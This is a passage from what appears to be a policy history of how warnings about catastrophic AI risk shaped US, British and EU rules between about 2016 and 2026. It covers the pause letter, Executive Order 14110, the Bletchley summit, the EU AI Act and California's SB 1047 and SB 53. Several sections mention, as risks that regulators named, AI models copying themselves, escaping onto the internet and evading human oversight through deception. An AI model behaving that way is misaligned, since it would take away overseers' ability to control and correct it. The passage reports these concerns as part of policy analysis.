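Galanos concluded that statements by famous outsiders such as Hawking and Musk affected government documents, while Schiff found few such statements in American ones. Schiff cited Galanos's paper as evidence of how prominent the warnings were in public debate, and he considered their absence from federal documents surprising for that reason.

Much of the disagreement between Galanos and Schiff comes from the places and documents they studied. Galanos also covered Britain and the European Union, where the traces of the warnings are clearest. Schiff studied only federal documents, nearly all from the executive branch. His sample did not include a 2018 House hearing at which Barbara Comstock quoted Musk.

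Galanos and Schiff also counted differently. Galanos looked for signs that the warnings had reached governments, for which one reference is enough, while Schiff measured how much space a subject took up. The White House's 2016 remark about unnamed "industry leaders" is a real trace of the warnings but a very small part of 2,300 pages. A warning can also help to start a discussion and then disappear from it. By the time an agency was writing about data access or car safety, its officials had no reason to mention Hawking, whether or not he had helped to put AI on the agenda.

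Schiff's figures are evidence against Galanos's claim that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Federal officials referred to experts in 57 of the 63 documents and gave them most of the work.

Both studies are consistent with the warnings having played a limited role in the United States, where specialists, agencies and companies decided which problems the government would work on. Neither study can show how much urgency the warnings added. Schiff recommended interviews as a next step. Officials who organised the 2016 workshops might be able to say whether they would have held one on safety and control without the warnings from Musk and Hawking.

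## A second wave of warnings and the government response, 2022–2024

Until late 2022, most people knew advanced AI only from films, news reports and other people's predictions. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write essays and computer code, and anyone with a web browser could judge it. Within a year, the heads of the British government and the European Commission had quoted a warning about human extinction in speeches, and the American president had ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. Governments refused the boldest requests, which were to pause development and to license developers.

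### ChatGPT and the pause letter

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and analyses 3.8 million tweets about it, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during the first two months. People in programming and mathematics tended to join early and approve, while people who wrote for a living came later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, and few early enthusiasts changed their minds. Economic interest and national culture explain much of this pattern, so the first reaction owed little to the warnings about extinction.

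Those warnings returned after OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also worried about propaganda and jobs. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

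The same institute's first letter, in 2015, had called only for research. This time the signatories called for rules, including a new regulator, outside audits, liability for harm and official tracking of large pools of computing power. No major laboratory announced a pause. On the day The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the letter, the British government published a policy paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

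Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) says he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Hinton had rejected that interpretation at the time, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

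On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven reports in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, avoided the phrase "existential risk" because people read different things into it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories, among them Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. LeCun called the fear of extinction from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

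Because the sentence described the danger precisely but included no remedy, company heads could sign it alongside people who wanted to stop them, much as the mild letter of 2015 had attracted both sides. Nearly any policy on AI safety would fit such an open request, so a match with later policy cannot show that the statement had influence.

### Altman asks for a licence

Two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) records that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice.

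Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and that he did not want it to repeat the mistake with AI. Their remarks suggest that a newly prominent product and the earlier failure on social media prompted the hearing, rather than the pause letter, although the Future of Life Institute did submit a memorandum that Blumenthal put in the record.

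Altman proposed that the government consider licensing and testing models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he said he would "form a new agency" that could also revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. One test he suggested would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency might be American or global.

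He was more guarded about why anyone would need such a test. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared most that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction in that answer, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

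Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed his approach. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Her proposal was close to the European Commission's original design for the AI Act. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, in something like a clinical trial.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency, but Congress did not create one. Durbin was struck that a company would plead for regulation, since many senators had built careers on the belief that the economy does best when government "gets the hell out of the way" (The Spokesman-Review, *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*).

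### The White House commitments

The White House had started sooner, on 4 May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. President Biden joined them briefly. According to Global Relay, a compliance firm, officials and companies then exchanged drafts of a set of promises, which the White House announced on 21 July. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their models for security before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that officials had consulted foreign governments, including those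 of Brazil, India and Israel.

WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes the testing promise as covering "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns, such as bio, cyber". The full text also named bias and a model's ability to copy itself. Few people outside AI safety had any reason to worry about self-copying software, so its inclusion two months after Altman's testimony is good evidence that the document reflected the specialists' fears.

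The companies gave up little, since they already did much of this testing and the promises about particular models covered only future ones more powerful than any then on sale. The promises were not legally enforceable. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called them "a critical step" and said an executive order would follow.

### Executive Order 14110

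Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles, including safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The opening statement of purpose warns of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and does not mention extinction.

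Section 4 set out companies' duties concerning "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

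A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training plans, who held the finished model, how it guarded the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Until the government set testing standards, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

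Since nobody could measure dangerousness directly, officials used computing power as a stand-in. The reporting duty initially applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the higher figure, so the order caught the next generation of models and left existing ones alone. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too if they could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would need

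10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to reach the threshold for a general model. The two limits together let officials see the machines capable of a very large training run as well as the companies that planned one.

The *Mission: Impossible* film popularly credited with inspiring the ideas in the order can at most have added to Biden's concern about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched the film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, with him at Camp David. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about", as Fortune (2023) reported. Reed also said that Biden's concern had been building for months, and IT Brew's *Biden White House issues executive order on AI* (2023) connects it to voice cloning. The film reached cinemas in July, after the White House had begun its talks with the companies.

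The RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked for the American military, is the better-documented source for the order. Its president, Jason Matheny, had been a White House technology adviser until 2022. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote that Matheny had openly said RAND helped draft the order. Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for section 4. He also found that the finished text included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. RAND said it had offered only initial recommendations for some provisions.

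Cruz wanted to discredit the order, but RAND did not deny taking part. His comparison of texts is weaker than it looks, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND may already have been helping with the draft. Even so, the reporting duty is the closest the American government came in this history to doing what people worried about advanced AI had requested. The pause letter's signatories had asked for "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability", and section 4 of the order required reporting on both.

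Rivalry with other countries also shaped section 4 of Biden's executive order on AI. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. An official worried mainly about China could have supported most of the section.

Under the order, a company with alarming test results had to report them but could still release its model, because it did not need a licence. According to Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*, the order was nevertheless the most far-reaching American policy on AI up to that point. The Associated Press's *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023) described it as a set of early guardrails that legislation could strengthen. Congress passed no such legislation, and President Trump revoked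 the order on 20 January 2025, as the U.S. Code notes.

### The Senate's Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three other senators from both parties held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates came to the first. Schumer said afterwards that when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand.

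The four senators devoted the eighth forum to "doomsday scenarios", the first time Senate leaders had given the subject a meeting of its own. In their conclusions, published in May 2024, they were most definite about research money, as Hurd and Kelly had been in 2018. They asked Congress to work up to at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, but left most questions about risk for committees to consider. They did not endorse a licensing agency, which some forum participants had asked for, as Altman had in May 2023.

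### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Britain's government changed its position faster than any other. In March 2023 it had promised to regulate AI lightly. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the extinction statement of 30 May in full, and said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely.

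In this speech, Sunak cited a warning more clearly than any other head of government did in the period. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The warnings therefore changed what his government studied, and how much it spent on that work, well before they changed any law.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes. Several governments and companies also agreed that state bodies should test new models before release. The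 signatories agreed to no binding rules, and the tests depended on the companies' consent.

Harris used her visit to draw attention to a wider range of AI risks. She described them as "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals, communities", and told reporters that false information was among the greatest threats to democracy.

Britain turned the £100 million task force it had set up that spring into the first AI Safety Institute. During the summit, the United States announced its own institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The US institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper the White House quoted in 2016. Japan and Canada set up institutes in 2024. At a second summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish safety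 frameworks and say when they would consider a model too dangerous, and governments agreed to link their institutes in a network.

The institutes were the closest thing yet to the body Musk had requested in 2017. They could learn more about AI models than any earlier government body could, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. But the institutes had no power to demand that access or to block a release. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

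### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

European governments noticed before ChatGPT existed that the Commission's 2021 proposal contained little about general-purpose models. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, drafted an article that mostly exempted general-purpose AI. France took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed duties for providers instead. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position extended some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but left the details to the Commission. Work on these rules had therefore begun about a year before ChatGPT's release, which made them the central dispute of the negotiation.

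Two groups that disagreed about much else pressed for the rules. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for them since 2021 because it feared very capable models. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, published a brief against exempting such models. More than 50 people and organisations supported it, including Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had criticised the pause letter for its attention to imaginary futures. The second group thought that bias and other faults in a large model would spread to every product built on it.

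On 17 April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, responded to the pause letter with one of their own. They found parts of the pause letter unnecessarily alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules tailored to "foundation models" and asked for a global summit. In June the Parliament voted for a version of the Act that required providers of these models to assess and reduce risks, register the models and, for systems like ChatGPT, summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

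Google and Microsoft had argued that the duties in the EU's AI Act should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to a document that Time magazine obtained. A week after asking senators to require licences for powerful AI models, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

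The most serious resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, a promising young French company whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both feared the rules would keep them from catching up with American companies. The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the rules, and the two sides compromised on 8 December after three days of talks.

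The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets two levels of obligations for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

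A speech and a recital connect these rules to the warnings. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of research on existential risk, recounts that von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement to the Parliament in September 2023. A recital of the finished Act mentions models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact words of the Bletchley declaration. The recital itself imposes no duty, but it is part of a 2024 statute that carries penalties. In 2017 members of the Parliament had cut a warning about losing control from their resolution on robots. Bengio later chaired a group that worked out how companies should comply with the Act.

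### What governments did with the requests

The pause letter is a useful checklist, because its signatories asked for specific things and because two large jurisdictions acted within two years.

| Request in the pause letter | United States by the end of 2024 | European Union by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium | None | None |
| New regulator for AI | None; a safety institute without powers | AI Office in the Commission, to supervise general-purpose models |
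| Tracking of capable models and computing power | Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters | Notification of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Voluntary promises and federal guidance | Legal duty from 2026 |
| Audits | Companies report their own test results | Companies test their own models; the AI Office may evaluate them |
| Liability for harm | No federal law | Product liability rules extended to software |

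Governments adopted the requested measures that gave them information and rejected those that would have stopped a company. Some of the measures had other supporters. European lawmakers had been discussing liability for robots since 2015, and marking synthetic images appealed to people worried about elections.

The second wave differed from the warnings of 2014 and 2015 in three ways. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, so legislators no longer had to take a physicist's word that AI was becoming powerful. Those giving warnings included leaders of the field such as Hinton and Bengio, and Galanos's complaint about "expanding experts" with borrowed authority does not apply to them. Some of the companies also asked for rules, whereas in 2017 Musk had been almost alone among executives in doing so. Officials also had solutions ready. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill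 of Rights eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the voluntary risk framework that Congress had ordered in 2021 appeared in January 2023. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT opened a policy window for proposals that several groups had been preparing for years.

The wording of the rules suggests that the warnings had an effect separate from that of the chatbot itself. The rules mention self-replication, loss of control and thresholds of computing power. These ideas came from people who worried about advanced AI, and a government reacting only to a popular chatbot would probably not have thought of them.

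### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Critics questioned the companies' motives for suddenly wanting regulation. Large firms can afford licences, audits and lawyers more easily than start-ups or universities, which often cannot afford them at all. Ng argued in October 2023 that big technology companies were promoting fear of extinction to get rules that would hold back open-source competitors. Gebru also distrusted people who had invested heavily in AI companies and then warned of the technology's dangers. Marcus told the senators that the companies' plan amounted to "Trust us".

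Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely, which does not fit a company plot. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products, and that many academics without a commercial stake signed the extinction statement. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, so this defence is not neutral either.

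The companies' conduct supports part of the objection. OpenAI asked for a licence in Washington, where Congress was unlikely to create one soon, and lobbied in Brussels to weaken rules that were close to becoming law. But if the companies wanted to keep out competitors, they failed. Neither the United States nor the EU introduced a licence, the American reporting duty applied only to models that were very expensive to train, and the EU gave smaller European firms and open-source developers some relief. IBM and Meta, unlike OpenAI, opposed licences for models. The evidence shows that companies tried to shape whatever rules might come, but it only weakly supports the claim that they invented the fear.

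### Donors, fellows and staff

A related objection concerns Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years. In October 2023 Politico reported that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would constrain technology firms now.

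Cruz added that the foundation had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while at the White House in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the center, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

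Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to borrow experts from universities. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. In those cases the money doesn't change anyone's opinion, but it does affect how many people with that opinion have jobs near the president. The main policy the newspaper credits to Buchanan, restricting sales of advanced chips to China, also had many supporters who cared only about national security.

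The money and the jobs are well documented. Whether the influence was undue depends on one's view of the policy and of how other interests hire and lobby. If this network wrote much of section 4, then concern about catastrophic AI did shape American policy, but more through prepared staff with draft language than through public alarm. These staff were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they were ready when ChatGPT led the president to want an order.

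### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites that view and goes further, arguing that people in wealthy countries who stress existential risk overlook suffering that AI already causes elsewhere.

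Swoboda and colleagues examine the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. The objection claims that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, allows companies to talk about the future instead of the present, and leads politicians to legislate for existential risk. They find little evidence that it has any of these effects. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models. They accept that there are some trade-offs, since money spent removing bias from training data would do little against a machine that escapes control.

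*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came up in 7.24 percent of the articles, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6 percent, and legal problems such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9 percent. The model put about 15 percent of a test sample in a plainly wrong category, but errors at that rate could hardly reverse the gap between existential risks and the other two categories.

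Opinion articles in Sweden show a similar order. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three Swedish-speaking academics divided the articles among themselves and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

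| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

In the Swedish debate, articles on short-term AI risks increased much more than those on long-term risks after ChatGPT's release. No politician or computer scientist wrote an article about long-term risk, and 13 of the computer scientists' 15 articles concerned short-term risks. One mathematician wrote four of the long-term articles. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate and politicians stayed mostly quiet, which is unusual in a country where parties have traditionally led opinion.

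The sample is small, and the study does not measure how often two readers would classify an article the same way. Its totals for some groups of authors differ by one or two articles from the sums of the rows. One researcher wrote two of the articles, which a colleague classified. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that existential risk dominated the debate everywhere after March 2023.

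A small share of coverage could still distract the people who read it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

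People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not rate it as less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they rated it as slightly more capable, by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered, the probability of so large a result by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the usual 5 percent limit. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. These results suggest that any distraction in individual readers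 is small and inconsistent.

The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics of the warnings are often more concerned about ministers, funders and regulators, who have fixed budgets and limited meeting time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Britain's institute spent most of its effort on the most capable models, and nobody has shown where its money and staff would otherwise have gone. The American order and the EU Act covered both kinds of danger, so in those two cases at least, lawmakers and officials added rules about advanced AI without abandoning their work on present harms.

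## State laws and the fight over a federal statute, 2024–2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the only federal requirement that AI companies report on their most powerful models. By then, without a law from Congress, several state legislatures were writing their own rules. The main dispute in American AI policy became whether Congress should override those rules and what, if anything, should replace them.

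### California and Colorado, 2024

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required their developers and the organisations using them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The approach resembled the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, and it addressed the kind of algorithmic bias ProPublica had documented in 2016. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with misgivings and said he would prefer a federal approach. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to narrow it.

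In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on infrastructure.

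The warnings clearly influenced the bill. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement of May 2023, co-sponsored it through its lobbying arm, and Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk all supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. A year earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for stricter rules than the bill's, but Congress had not acted, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no rules for the time being.

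California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That month he signed two narrower AI bills. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires large companies to mark AI-generated images, sound and video.

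### What survived the veto

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) offered principles for legislators to consider but endorsed no particular bill. Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Wiener dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

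New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed before it became law. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

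CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state proposals had stalled and that those that passed mostly required what companies already did. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the large laboratories had promised to publish safety plans. SB 53 made that promise a legal requirement, so a company can no longer quietly drop its plan. Concern about catastrophe shaped the state bills, but the ones that passed mainly require disclosure, much as Biden's order did.

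### Washington against the states

The new administration wanted to remove rules, including state rules. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's large budget bill by one vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would lose access to some federal broadband money if they regulated AI. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

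The vote count is the most quoted number in the dispute, but it overstates opposition to preemption. The 99 senators who voted to remove the clause included some who still wanted preemption, among them Cruz, who voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Many of the others objected to losing laws on child safety, consumer protection and deepfakes. State attorneys general and Republican governors had complained about federal interference. Hardly anyone was defending a law about catastrophic risk, since no state had yet enacted one. The vote shows that senators would not ban state rules without offering something in return.

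Supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and it criticised Colorado's law by name. In 2020 Trump's budget office had only encouraged agencies to address burdensome state laws.

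A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order also called for a proposal to Congress. The White House published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on AI development, protect children and electricity customers, and avoid creating a new AI regulator. The administration had also opposed international oversight that February, when Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

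### Mythos and the White House

The Trump administration's statements and actions on AI risk changed remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the model's cyberattack abilities unprecedented. Bullock, a researcher at a legal institute that studies AI, wrote that before the announcement officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

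At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews may have been less voluntary than the order suggested. By August, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to a policy blueprint from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The group favours regulation, so it had no reason to exaggerate how much Trump was already regulating. If the group was right, the administration had revoked a duty to report on models but was now holding some models back, without a statute that set out when it could do so.

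Mythos was a focusing event even though it was a demonstration and harmed nobody. Officials who had been unmoved by predictions about superintelligence responded to a model that could break into computers. Their concern was national security, which had also motivated much of American AI policy before 2021. Their evidence came from a company's announcement about its own product.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

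On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text mainly about model safety and the workforce.

The draft borrowed heavily from California's SB 53, including its revenue figure and thresholds for harm. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and it defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans, explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the risks of using those models internally, including the risk that a model might get around human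 oversight. The maximum penalty was $1 million a day.

The draft also went further than California on outside checks. Each large developer would have had to retain at least one "independent verification organization", a private body licensed to judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, would have issued the licences, and the draft would have raised its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year. Trahan's staff argued that private organisations could adapt faster than a federal regulator. But companies would choose their own evaluators, as they choose their financial auditors, and an evaluator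 that is too strict may lose clients.

Parts of the plan moved separately. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the center into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What preemption would have removed

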